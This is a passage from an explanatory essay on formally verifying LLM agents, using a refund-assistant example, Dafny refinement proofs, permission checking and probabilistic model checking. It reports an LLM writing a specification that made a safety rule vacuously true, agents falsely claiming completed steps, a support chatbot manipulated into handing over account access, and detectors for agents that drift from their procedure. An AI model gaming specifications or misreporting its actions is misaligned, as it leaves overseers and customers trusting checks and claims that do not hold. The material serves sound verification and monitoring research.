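The theorem is that Π then holds at every step of the program. The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of the program, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The first condition gives m₀ ~ c₀. If mᵢ ~ cᵢ, then by the second condition the formal model can take the same action aᵢ and reach a state mᵢ₊₁ with mᵢ₊₁ ~ cᵢ₊₁. The formal model therefore has a complete run with the same actions as the program. Φ holds at each step of that run, so by the third condition Π holds at each step of the program. The proof does not depend on how the language model chose its actions.

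The third condition, safety preservation, is needed because the first two could still hold when an event in the program is paired with the wrong event in the formal model. Suppose someone pairs the program's payment event with the formal model's "no effect" event. The formal model would be safe because it never pays anyone, while the program paid unverified customers. This pairing violates safety preservation because Φ is true of the "no effect" step and Π is false of the payment.

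### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which each step returns a label that determines the next arrow. They verified the loop that follows these arrows, for an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the program allows file reads only within a chosen folder, allows calls only to tools on an approved list, and never exceeds a maximum number of steps. None of these rules is about the order of events, but a transition predicate can express "verification before payment" because it has access to the stored state.

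The proof links an abstract state machine containing the rules to a more detailed one describing the loop, and then to executable Dafny code. Dafny compiles that code to Python. The guarantee applies to an agent that runs on this generated Python, so a developer who kept PocketFlow's original loop would not get it.

Dafny proves an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. This lets it handle lists and counters of any size, without listing states one by one as a model checker does. The rule alone is often too weak to serve as the invariant. Suppose the refund controller pays whenever it is in Decide and the language model chooses Pay. The verifier would have to consider a state in which the controller is in Decide with no identity on record, and the next step could break the rule. The correct flow never reaches that state, but the proof has to include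 this fact, for example as "whenever the controller is in Decide, identity is on record".

Writing such specifications and proofs by hand takes specialists a long time, so Moon and Varshney had language models write them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and proof. A language model given the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, so the step that derives the safety rule receives only a description of the interface and a template of properties. Later steps have access to the code but cannot change the rule.

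Before the final verification, each specification has to pass three tests. First, Dafny must parse and type-check it within 30 seconds. Second, verification must fail when most of the invariant is removed and the supporting proofs are emptied. If it succeeded, the specification would require almost nothing. Third, verification must fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file.

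The researchers tried this on two applications, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They made four runs, with and without the restriction on seeing the code. Every specification passed, and Dafny completed every proof. Verification took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the loop, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. This is little effort for a machine-checked proof. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on an interface with dozens of kinds of action, which would need more cases.

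One specification passed all the tests but did not restrict which documents the agent read. The document application keeps a list of documents it has read, but the template had fields only for file reads and tool calls. With access to the code, the language model identified this mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty, which made the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" automatically true. When the language model had no access to the code, it represented document reads as tool calls, so the rule did restrict them.

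The refund assistant could have the same fault if its specification had a payment log but no step that added a payment to it. A proof that all logged payments follow verification would then be worthless, because the log would always be empty. A reachability check would reveal the fault by showing that the formal model has no path to a state with a payment in the log. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check of this kind.

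### A payment the controller can refuse

The shop can apply the method by making Pay one of the typed actions, along with repeating and handing over to a human. When the language model returns Pay, the controller calls the payment service if the stored record contains "identity verified" and the conversation is in Decide. Otherwise it rejects the action and emits the event with no effect.

The proof of the refund rule is now short. The rule allows a payment if identity is on record, and the controller doesn't make one otherwise. The proof no longer depends on how the conversation reached Decide, so it holds even if some arrows in the flow are wrong. It also covers the customer whose conversation resumed after the overnight repair and the one whom the timeout handler let through. The flow is still useful for other rules.

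The action should also limit what the language model can choose. If the model supplied an account number for Pay, it could send a verified customer's refund to somebody else. The controller can instead take the card and the maximum amount from the order, so that the language model decides only whether to pay.

In design A, the proof can also cover the passcode check. A second rule requires that the controller add "identity verified" to the record only when the customer's digits equal the digits it sent, and the verifier can check the code that compares them. In design B, the proof treats the language model's yes or no as another arbitrary value, so it has to allow for the model outputting yes for every impostor. It can still show that no payment happens without a yes.

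The check does not prevent a second payment after a retry, because identity is still on record. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a checking program that address this by limiting how many times each permission can be used. The checking program, written in the proof language Lean, deducts a use before the tool runs, and a failed call still counts. With a limit of one, the refund assistant could never attempt a second payment, so a member of staff would have to complete the refund if the payment service rejected the first attempt.

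### Changing the rules later

A proof about one version of the controller doesn't cover the next, and changes to permissions can have odd effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The program checks an ordered list of permissions and uses the first that fits. The first permission allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. But it can delete A again, which the old list did not allow.

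Agenra checks such changes with another simulation, between the old permissions and the new ones. If every use that the old permissions allow has a matching use under the new ones, every sequence of calls that used to work still works. Of 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote as tests, the method approved all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

Approval means only that every old conversation still works. If the shop raised the limit from one refund per conversation to two, the change would pass, but the assistant could now pay twice. The shop would have to re-prove the safety rule separately.

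### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't cover. For the refund assistant, the most important part is the assumption that every external effect passes through the checked interface. The code for the €5 credit in Identify violates this assumption because it calls the payment service directly, without a Pay action. The theorem about Pay actions therefore remains true even though the credit is paid.

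*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) relies on the same assumption. Its only assumption about the language model is that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it reaches an outside service. The shop can make this more likely by giving the payment password only to the process that runs the verified controller, so that other code cannot make payments. Moon and Varshney likewise recommend isolating the agent's process, and they warn against general-purpose actions such as running a shell command. A proof can limit when the agent runs a command, but if the agent may then run any command, the proof does little to limit the effects.

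The rule is also part of the trusted base. Moon and Varshney's file rule requires each path to start with the name of the permitted folder. If that is a plain text comparison, the path "/shop/../private" passes for the folder "/shop", even though ".." leads back out of it. The program would then need to simplify the path before checking it, and a proof of the rule as written would not reveal that this step was missing.

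The rule that no payment is made until identity is on record holds even if the code connecting the language model to the controller misreads the model's output. Suppose that code interprets "don't pay yet" as the action Pay. The controller still rejects the payment if identity is not on record, because the proof allows for Pay at any moment. A verified customer, however, might receive a refund even though the model's output was not to pay yet. For the rule to hold, the connecting code only has to return a valid action and have no way to affect the outside world except through the controller.

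Dafny's verifier and compiler could contain errors too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the problems that people have found in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. All of them were in the specification or the unverified parts. This suggests that the refund assistant's developers should spend their remaining testing time on the rule, the connecting code and the payment service.

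Simultaneous changes to data remain a weak point. Moon and Varshney's state machine leaves out concurrency, and Agenra's proofs assume one call at a time. Khan proved that three designs for managing shared data refine their formal models, but those proofs also treat operations one at a time and rely on the locks working correctly. The refund controller should reread the record after the language model has answered, and lock it until the payment call is complete, so that the fraud team's deletion is taken into account.

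If nobody has verified the controller, comparing its logs with the formal model takes less work than proving refinement. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how engineers did this for a system already in production. The comparison exposed bugs in the program that checking the specification could not find. The shop could replay each day's conversations against the seven-state flow, which would immediately show any jump from Identify to Decide. Unlike refinement, this method covers only conversations that have already happened, and it needs a complete log. If the controller paid the €5 credit in Identify without logging it, the comparison would miss the payment.

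### Free text

Replies to the customer are harder to control than payments. The shop can define a typed action "send message" whose argument is text, and prove that the controller sends messages only to the current customer and never after End. But the proof has to allow for every possible text, including a false promise of a refund. Moon and Varshney exclude rules about truthfulness and deception from their method because those rules depend on what the words mean.

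To enforce "never promise a refund before paying it", the controller would need code that decides whether a message is a promise. A filter for the word "refund" would block "I can't discuss your refund yet" and let through "the money will reach you on Friday". If a second language model classified the messages, its output would be another arbitrary value. The shop could prove that the controller sends only messages the second model approves, but not that the model classifies them correctly.

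Fixed templates avoid the problem. The language model could choose an action such as "ask for the passcode" or "confirm the refund", and the controller would supply the wording. The shop could then prove that the confirmation goes out only after the payment service has reported success. Templates suit Identify and Pay, where the assistant has little to discuss. In Decide, where a customer may need to explain how a blender jug cracked, they would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

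Agenra offers a partial alternative, which is to check where a text came from. In its main example, an agent may email a report only if the text came from a function that removes the confidential fields. Under the first version of this rule, an attacker could have the agent run the function on a different document and send the result instead. Shivakumar and colleagues prevented this by adding a second rule about the function's input. The refund controller could similarly require any amount in a message to come from the order database, although the sentence around the amount could still be misleading.

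Confidentiality is easier to protect than truth because the controller also controls what the language model receives as input. If the controller withholds the order details until the customer's identity is on record, a reply in the Identify state cannot disclose them unless the model guesses them correctly or the customer has already typed them. The shop can prove this without analysing the reply.

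## What if the user or the rule is misread?

The proofs so far concern what the controller records, and a record can be false. Suppose an impostor in design B answers the language model's questions using an order confirmation found in someone else's bin. The language model accepts the answers, the controller records "identity verified", and the shop pays the impostor, even though the path satisfies ¬*pay* W *verified*.

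The model checker was right to approve this path. It proved that whenever the controller pays, "identity verified" is already on record. To conclude that the shop pays only account owners, one must also assume that every customer recorded as verified owns the account. The formal model can't establish this, because the label *verified* describes the controller's state, not the customer. A proof about labels applies to real conversations only as far as the labels are correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about access control: if an attacker can forge an identity, "the policy decides correctly on false premises".

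Design A needs a weaker assumption because a proof can cover the passcode check. The shop has to assume only that nobody but the owner can read messages sent to the phone number on the account. A fraudster could still phone the owner, pretend to work for the shop and ask for the passcode. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that passkeys prevent this kind of attack because the owner's device signs a challenge only for the site it registered with.

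An impostor could also change the contact details first. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an attack on Instagram accounts that the news site 404 Media had uncovered. The hackers used a VPN to appear to be in the owner's region, then asked Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on the account. The new address let them complete two-factor authentication. A code comparison can therefore work perfectly and still admit the wrong person, so any route for changing an account's phone number needs a guard at least as strong as the one on refunds.

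In design B, the shop has to assume that the language model judges correctly. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on simulated retail conversations in which the customer gave a real email address and a name that didn't match the account. A written policy required the email, name and postcode to agree before the language model disclosed or changed anything. The language models handled between 12% and 73% of the tasks correctly, and they did no better when the false name looked nothing like the email address. The test doesn't include the strongest current language models. But ordinary code can compare two names without any judgement, and Lyu and colleagues recommend that the tools enforce such checks.

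### What each kind of guard supports

The refund assistant could compute its guards in four ways.

| Guard | Example | What a proof can establish | What the shop still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison in code | The customer's digits equal the passcode | The record appears only after the digits match | Only the owner could read the passcode |
| Form or button | The customer presses "Refund to my card" | The controller recorded the option that the customer pressed | The customer understood the option |
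| A tool's answer | The order database returns "delivered" | The controller recorded what the tool returned | The answer is correct and up to date |
| The language model's judgement | "Do these answers prove identity?" | The controller received a yes | The yes is correct |

A comparison in code can accept inexact matches. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on a simulated electricity company's billing line. A verification tool checked the caller's account number, name and one more detail, and the account tools could not run until it succeeded. The software matched names with Soundex, which treats names that sound alike as equal, so "Robert" would match "Rupert". This makes sense on the telephone, but a proof about that code would establish only that the names sound alike.

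The agents respected the restriction on account access in 99.0% of graded calls. This includes calls in which the caller never passes the check, as long as the agent discloses nothing and uses no account tool. The figure is therefore not the rate of successful identification, as Meyer and colleagues point out.

Buttons are better for recording what a user wants than for establishing facts. If a customer writes "I'd take the money if a new jug can't come this week", the language model has to decide whether that is a request for a refund. If the customer presses "Refund to my card", the model has nothing to interpret. But ticking a box marked "I own this account" doesn't prove that the person owns it.

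A tool can return a correct result that doesn't answer the question at hand. In the billing test, one tool reported arrears on the customer's bill but not missed instalments under a separate payment arrangement. It returned zero for customers who had an overdue instalment, and the agents repeated that figure. Three of the 100 tasks depended on this distinction, and none of the fourteen voice systems completed any of them.

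The guarantee also depends on how a shop combines its guards. If the shop requires both the passcode and a yes from the language model, the proof for design A still applies and a mistaken yes does no harm. If it accepts either one, to help customers who have lost their phones, any fraudster can claim to have lost a phone, and the guarantee is no better than design B's.

Separate labels let the formal model show the difference. Suppose the developer splits Verified into two states, one for each method, and labels the passcode version *coded*. The developer also splits Pay and labels payments above €50 *large*. The shop can then prove

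¬*large* W *coded*

With one payment per conversation, a misjudgement by the language model can cost at most €50 each time.

### Replies that claim a step nobody took

In the opposite error, the recorded state is correct but the reply is false. *HINTBench* (2026) calls this a "state false report" and gives the example of an agent that tells a user it has submitted an order that is still a draft.

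*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes several support-desk tasks in which following an instruction would deceive the customer. In one, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but the agent has no tool for issuing credits, so any confirmation would be false. In another, the operator instructs the agent never to say that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance, even though nobody has sent it there.

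Customers have trouble noticing errors because they can't see the record. In Meyer and colleagues' test, simulated callers considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed the grading. Some failed for reasons other than a false claim, such as an omitted figure, so 54.2% is not the rate of false claims.

False reports are easier to detect than false identities because the controller records its own actions. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a language model grader checks that the spoken reply matches what the tool returned. Developers can also train a model to avoid false reports. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice system that may tell the user that work is starting but is penalized in training for promising success too early. Fixed templates can rule out false reports, which training only makes rarer.

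### Conversations that leave the procedure

A reply can also be plausible in itself and come at the wrong point. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this procedural hallucination. They describe the intended procedure as a tuple W = (S, A, δ, O). Here S is the set of conversation states, A is the set of actions open to the agent, and O is its objective. The function δ: S × U → S gives the next state from the current state and the user's input, where U is the set of inputs. They define four kinds of departure by the part that goes wrong:

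- The agent follows a different procedure, with its own S, A and δ. It starts searching for flats when the user wants to book a viewing.
- The agent keeps S, A and O but replaces δ, so it skips, repeats or reorders steps.
- The agent pursues a different objective, such as promoting co-living.
- The agent keeps its objective but adds a competing one, such as confirming every detail.

The refund assistant's controller prevents such departures in its own records but not in the text of the replies. A change of objective might not appear in the flow. For example, an assistant that tried to sell the customer a new blender every time it entered the Decide state would still take only permitted transitions.

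Burdisso and colleagues built their test from STAR, a collection of conversations in which people played customer and system according to written workflows. They gave the same instructions to two copies of Gemma 4 31B, a language model with downloadable weights, and kept 2,134 of the resulting conversations. They then reran each conversation with the same random seed, which reproduced its opening almost word for word, and inserted an instruction to deviate. They used four kinds of deviation at four different points, which gave 16 altered versions of each conversation and 36,278 conversations in total, including the originals.

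The researchers therefore know the turn at which each altered conversation leaves the procedure. Thirty people who checked a sample recognised the inserted behaviour in 91% of the altered conversations and placed its start within one turn of the true point in 77%.

The study tests methods of finding departures and does not measure how often assistants depart by themselves. In the task closest to monitoring, each method had to identify the first wrong turn. The statistical detectors process one turn at a time. They group turns with similar functions, learn from normal conversations which groups follow which, and flag improbable steps. Five open-weight language models, from GPT-OSS-20B to Llama 3.3 70B, were given the whole conversation, with or without the written workflow.

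| Method | Average error, in turns | Altered conversations flagged | Normal conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detectors | 1.9–2.2 | 93–95% | 12–16% |
| Language models without the workflow | 4.5–6.5 | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| Language models with the workflow | 1.8–2.6 | 93–97% | 17–82% |

When the language models could see the workflow, they were much more accurate at finding the turn where a conversation departed from it, which is one practical reason to write the workflow down. The statistical detectors had an advantage because they had learned from normal conversations about the same tasks, produced by the same language model. They were about four turns off for competing objectives, compared with less than two for the other departures.

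False alarms would burden a shop. If 10 in 1,000 conversations departed from the procedure, a detector at the better end of these ranges would flag about nine of them, along with roughly 120 that followed it.

Burdisso and colleagues also tested whether a distance measure could rank the four altered versions by how early they left the procedure. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Comparing whole conversations by meaning, which can miss differences in procedure when the topic is the same, scored 0.52 to 0.75, while matching them turn by turn scored 0.81 to 0.85.

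### Turning the conversation into logic

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, propose checking the content of a conversation by translating it into logic. They treat a dialogue as a sequence of moves that open a topic, assert something or close the topic. An assertion is a pair ⟨S, c⟩ with supporting statements S and a conclusion c. A function f turns it into the rule "if S, then c", and these rules together form the dialogue theory Σ_D. The verifier adds the rules of the dialogue, Σ_P, and the properties that the agent should have, Σ_V. The conversation passes if no contradiction follows:

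Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

In their example, an agent asserts that *p* leads to *q* and later that *q* leads to *r*, while Σ_V says that *r* must not follow from *p*. The refund assistant might write "Your parcel came forty days ago, so this is a late claim" and, some turns later, "As it's a late claim, I can offer a full refund." If shop policy forbids a full refund after forty days, the two statements contradict it only when combined. The seven-state flow can't reveal this, because the whole exchange takes place in the Decide state.

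The difficulty is f, which maps the language model's output to formal dialogue states. Nieves and colleagues concede that this output is noisy and depends on context, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to do the mapping. If f misses the offer of a full refund, the theory stays consistent and the conversation passes. Using another language model to compute f would base the proof on an unproved judgement, as in design B. Nieves and colleagues also acknowledge that a contradiction may come from an inadequate or overly strict Σ_V rather than from a mistake by the agent.

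An assistant can also be consistent but wrong, since one that mistakes an impostor for the owner throughout a conversation need not contradict itself. The proposal is useful for policies that depend on several statements together, but the paper reports no experiment, so the claim in its title goes well beyond its evidence.

### A well-formed formula for the wrong rule

Even with correct labels, the formula itself may not say what the shop means. Suppose the shop's handbook says: "When the assistant identifies a customer, it must not pay a refund until the identity is verified." A developer or a language model might translate this as

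□(*identify* → (¬*pay* W *verified*))

where *identify* is true in the state Identify. The original flow satisfies this formula, but so does the faulty flow with the state "Resume case". The path Greet → Resume case → Decide → Pay never enters Identify, so the condition before the arrow is never true and the formula requires nothing. The shop would receive a proof for a flow that pays unverified customers.

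Another plausible attempt at "every payment needs verification" is □(*pay* → ◇*verified*), but this formula requires verification after the payment. The correct flow therefore fails, and the model checker returns Greet, Identify, Verified, Decide, Pay, End as a counterexample. Anyone who reads that path can see that the conversation is fine and the formula is wrong. A formula that accepts bad conversations is more dangerous because the model checker reports only success.

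The shop's own formula would have a gap if one conversation could involve several accounts. It doesn't say whose identity the controller has verified, so a customer could prove ownership of one account and collect a refund on a neighbour's. The rule would have to hold separately for every account *a*:

¬*pay*(*a*) W *verified*(*a*)

The tools in Meyer and colleagues' billing test enforce this by always using the account that the caller verified.

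### How often translations go wrong

Early results were poor. *Planetarium* (2024) tested translation from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to a computer. GPT-4o's output looked valid in 94.4% of cases but was correct in only 24.8%. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck, largely because of figures from one such benchmark.

Language models have since become much better at this task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems at a time. GPT-5.5's final answers had the right meaning in 93% to 98% of cases, and Opus 4.7's in all of them. Each model could make up to two repairs, but at least 93% of first attempts were already right. However, the problem descriptions were fairly formal and close in structure to the PDDL the models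 had to write.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models from 2025 on 90 informal goals, more than half of them written by people who had never written PDDL. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed in the vocabulary provided, but each model still wrote a formula for two to four of those. A model could also write a formula for the shop's rule "never promise a refund before paying it", even though the labels *verified*, *pay* and *end* can't express it.

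Translation into temporal logic is closer to the shop's problem. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six language models translate each one five times. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right in 83% of attempts, and the weakest in 63%. At 83%, a shop with thirty rules would get about five wrong formulas.

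One requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions, was translated correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when one did, so a system that allowed the override in that case would still satisfy the formula. The refund mistranslation with *identify* fails for the same reason.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation behind it was correct. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 translate plans into formal models and temporal-logic formulas, and used a model checker to decide whether each plan was valid. Some of the formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans accepted, was 96.3%, excluding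 the 6.87% of cases with no usable result. GPT-5 scored 99.65% when asked directly whether each plan was valid. The translation thus made the verdicts slightly worse, but it produced formal models and formulas that a person can inspect.

### Finding the wrong formula

Someone who knows the refund policy but no logic can help by marking short example conversations as allowed or forbidden. For example, they would mark "Greet, Identify, Human, End" as allowed and "Greet, Resume case, Decide, Pay, End" as forbidden. The formula with *identify* accepts the second conversation, so that formula is wrong. The examples need to include conversations that skip a step, because the two formulas give the same result for ordinary successful refunds.

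Testing the formula on deliberately broken flows makes the search more systematic. If End stays final, adding any one of six arrows to the seven-state flow allows an unverified payment: from Greet, Identify or Human to either Decide or Pay. The correct formula rejects all six broken flows. The formula with *identify* accepts the two with an arrow from Greet and rejects the other four, so a developer who tested only one broken flow could easily have missed the fault.

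People should read the counterexamples from both kinds of test, because a counterexample is an ordinary conversation path that they can follow without training in logic. Newcomb and Ochoa also suggest having the language model explain each formula, drawing the formula as a timeline, and checking every implication by hand. The language model that wrote a formula may repeat its misreading when it explains the formula, so the timeline is the more independent check.

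Asking another language model to approve the translation is a weaker safeguard. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from a critic based on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller language model, and found that 13 matched the human judgement. The critic accepted three of the seven translations that people considered unfaithful.

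## Can the probability of a forbidden conversation be calculated?

A worst-case proof can't show how often the language model in design B will accept an impostor's answers as proof of identity. If the shop has figures for how the model responds to impostors, it can calculate the probability of paying an impostor.

### The impostor as a Markov chain

Suppose that each time an impostor answers the questions, the language model accepts the answers with probability 0.01, asks again with probability 0.70 and hands over to staff with probability 0.29. With these probabilities, this part of the flow is a Markov chain, defined as a tuple (S, P, s₀, AP, L). The states S, propositions AP and labels L are the same as in a transition system, and s₀ is the initial state. P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, regardless of what came before s, and the probabilities of all transitions from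 each state add up to 1.

Let x be the probability that an impostor in Identify eventually reaches Verified. The next move leads to Verified with probability 0.01, and back to Identify, where the chance is x again, with probability 0.70. Otherwise it leads to Human, from which the impostor can't reach Verified. Therefore:

x = 0.01 + 0.70x

This gives 0.30x = 0.01, so x is 1/30, or about 3.3%. That is more than three times the chance on a single attempt, because the impostor gets 3.3 attempts on average.

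A limit on attempts reduces the risk. If the controller hands over to a member of staff after the third failure, the probability is 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.70² × 0.01 = 2.19%. A limit of five gives 2.77%. The stricter limit need not block many honest customers. If the language model accepts an owner's answers with probability 0.80, asks again with 0.15 and hands over with 0.05, then 94.1% of owners pass with unlimited attempts and 93.8% with three.

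The limit on attempts has to apply to the account rather than the conversation. If an impostor can start each conversation with a clean record, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success is 20% over ten conversations of three attempts each and more than 50% over 32 conversations.

An impostor who reaches Verified still has to get the language model to choose "pay" in Decide. The shop may have no figures for how often this happens, but it can assume the worst, that the model always chooses "pay". The 2.19% is then an upper limit on the probability that an impostor is paid. If one conversation in 500 involves an impostor, the shop pays an impostor in at most about one in 23,000 conversations.

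The calculation assumes that the third attempt is just like the first, but the language model reads the whole transcript, and the impostor learns from the model's questions. The formal model can allow for this with a separate state for each attempt. If the chance of acceptance rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and then 0.04, while the chance of another question stays at 0.70, the total chance of acceptance is 4.36%, about twice the original figure.

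### Stating the requirement

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for requirements like "the shop pays at most 3% of impostors". A PCTL property has the form P∼p(ρ), where ρ is a condition on a path, p is a probability and ∼ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. The shop's requirement is:

P≤0.03(◇*pay*)

The chain satisfies it with three attempts but not with unlimited attempts. The chain describes only impostors, so every payment in it goes to the wrong person. This avoids the earlier problem that the label *verified* doesn't show who the customer is.

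PCTL can also combine safety with progress. The example in Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, is a robot that must reach its goal without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99:

P≥0.99(¬*collision* U *goal*)

A developer who wants the probability itself can leave out the bound. A probabilistic model checker such as Storm then sets up an equation for each state, like the one for x, and solves the equations together. Storm calculates the probability for the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, rather than estimating it from a sample of paths as simulation would.

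### When the impostor has a choice

The Markov chain assumes that every impostor behaves in the same random way. A Markov decision process drops this assumption by adding free choices. In each state somebody chooses an action from the set Act, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a children's board game. The roll of the die is random, but when it shows a basket, the player may pick any fruit. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so the result is a Markov chain.

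Suppose an impostor has three attempts and can switch between two tactics, quiet guessing and claiming an emergency. Quiet guessing has the probabilities used above. Claiming an emergency works more often, with probability 0.02, but the language model asks again with probability only 0.30 and hands over with probability 0.68. The calculation works backwards from the last attempt and keeps the better result for the impostor in each row.

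| Attempts left | Success if the impostor guesses now | Success if the impostor claims an emergency now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 2.40% | 2.60% |
| 3 | 2.82% | 2.78% |

For instance, guessing with two attempts left succeeds with probability 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 2.40%. The best plan is to guess once and then claim an emergency twice, which succeeds with probability 2.82%. Guessing every time succeeds with probability 2.19%, and claiming an emergency every time with probability 2.78%. A shop that calculated the risk of each tactic separately would therefore miss the worst case.

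The maximum probability over all policies, written P_max, is the right figure to report when users have a reason to adapt. It covers every way of mixing the two tactics, including random ones. Fixed probabilities better suit honest customers, who have no reason to study the assistant, and events such as a failed payment. One formal model can contain both. It can also treat the language model's choice in Decide as free, as the shop did above when it assumed the worst about payment.

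The maximum covers only the tactics that have been included. Allowing the impostor to type any text would solve this, but some text, such as the owner's real order history, might fool the language model almost every time. The maximum would then be close to 1, which is little better than the worst-case result.

### Querying a language model in every state

Instead of assuming probabilities, a developer can build the formal model from a real language model's choices, using the tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. The tool needs five inputs:

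- a Markov decision process that describes the environment
- the language model, f
- a PCTL property
- an encoder, I, that converts a state into a prompt
- a parser, O, that converts the reply into an action

The choice in state s is then π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The tool obtains the choice for the initial state, adds only the states that choice can lead to, and repeats this for each one. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

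The experiments tested five small language models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and sideways otherwise. The other tasks were driving a taxi to a petrol station and trading on a simplified stock market. The baseline was a network trained on each task by trial and error.

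| Language model | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained baseline | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's 0 probability of falling into a hole on the ice may not reflect skill. Its chain had only four reachable states and ten transitions, the same counts that result from answering "up" every time. A player who does that slides along the top row, which has no holes, and never reaches the goal.

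These results are weak evidence about current language models. Gross later had two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write every weight of a small neural network that then made the decisions. They did this 18 times across three tasks, and every network reached the maximum possible probability of success. On Frozen Lake that maximum is 0.822, which leaves a 0.178 chance of falling in, so the trained baseline in the table was already about as good as possible.

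Gross's experiments also show that the accuracy of individual decisions can be a poor predictor of what happens over a whole path. Two networks for a taxi task chose a best action in only 39% of states, yet they always completed the task because the wrong choices did not affect the outcome in the states where they occurred. In another test, the taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. A round of corrections raised one network's accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% but reduced its probability of meeting this requirement from 1 to 0. Storm detected the failure, and one more correction fixed it. Similarly, a language model in the refund assistant could choose correctly in 98% of test cases and still choose wrongly at a point that every impostor reaches.

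### What the querying method requires

The tool works only when each choice depends on the current state alone, so it can't handle design B's identity check, which has to read whatever the customer has typed. The method could work in Decide if customers filled in a form. If the form offered six reasons for a return, four ranges for the age of the order and three for its price, the shop would need only 72 prompts to cover every case.

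The tool also requires the same prompt to always produce the same reply, so the researchers ran the language models on their own computer with fixed random seeds. If a reply changes after the check, the chain no longer describes the system.

Hosted language models, which customers reach over the internet, often give different outputs for the same prompt. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments on eight language models, with fixed seeds and the temperature at zero, which should make the software always choose the most probable token. The hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, and the locally run ones 95.6%. The gap was smaller in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), where the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for the hosted GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a local Llama 3.1 8B. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM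 System Settings in Hosted Environments* found that accuracy also varied, by up to 15% across ten runs.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists several causes that a shop can't control: providers process requests in batches, replace the low-level code that does the arithmetic, and update language models without announcing it.

Developers can't set the temperature to zero on many newer language models. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, silently ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5. According to the software vendor Future AGI, Anthropic rejects any value but the default for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't support the setting when reasoning is on.

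For the refund assistant, changes in the decision matter more than changes in wording. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek's reasoning model in which two runs on the same prompt gave the same correct answer, although the derivations differed and one used about 13% more reasoning tokens. The shop should therefore count how often the assistant's yes-or-no decision changes, which the 22.1% figure doesn't show.

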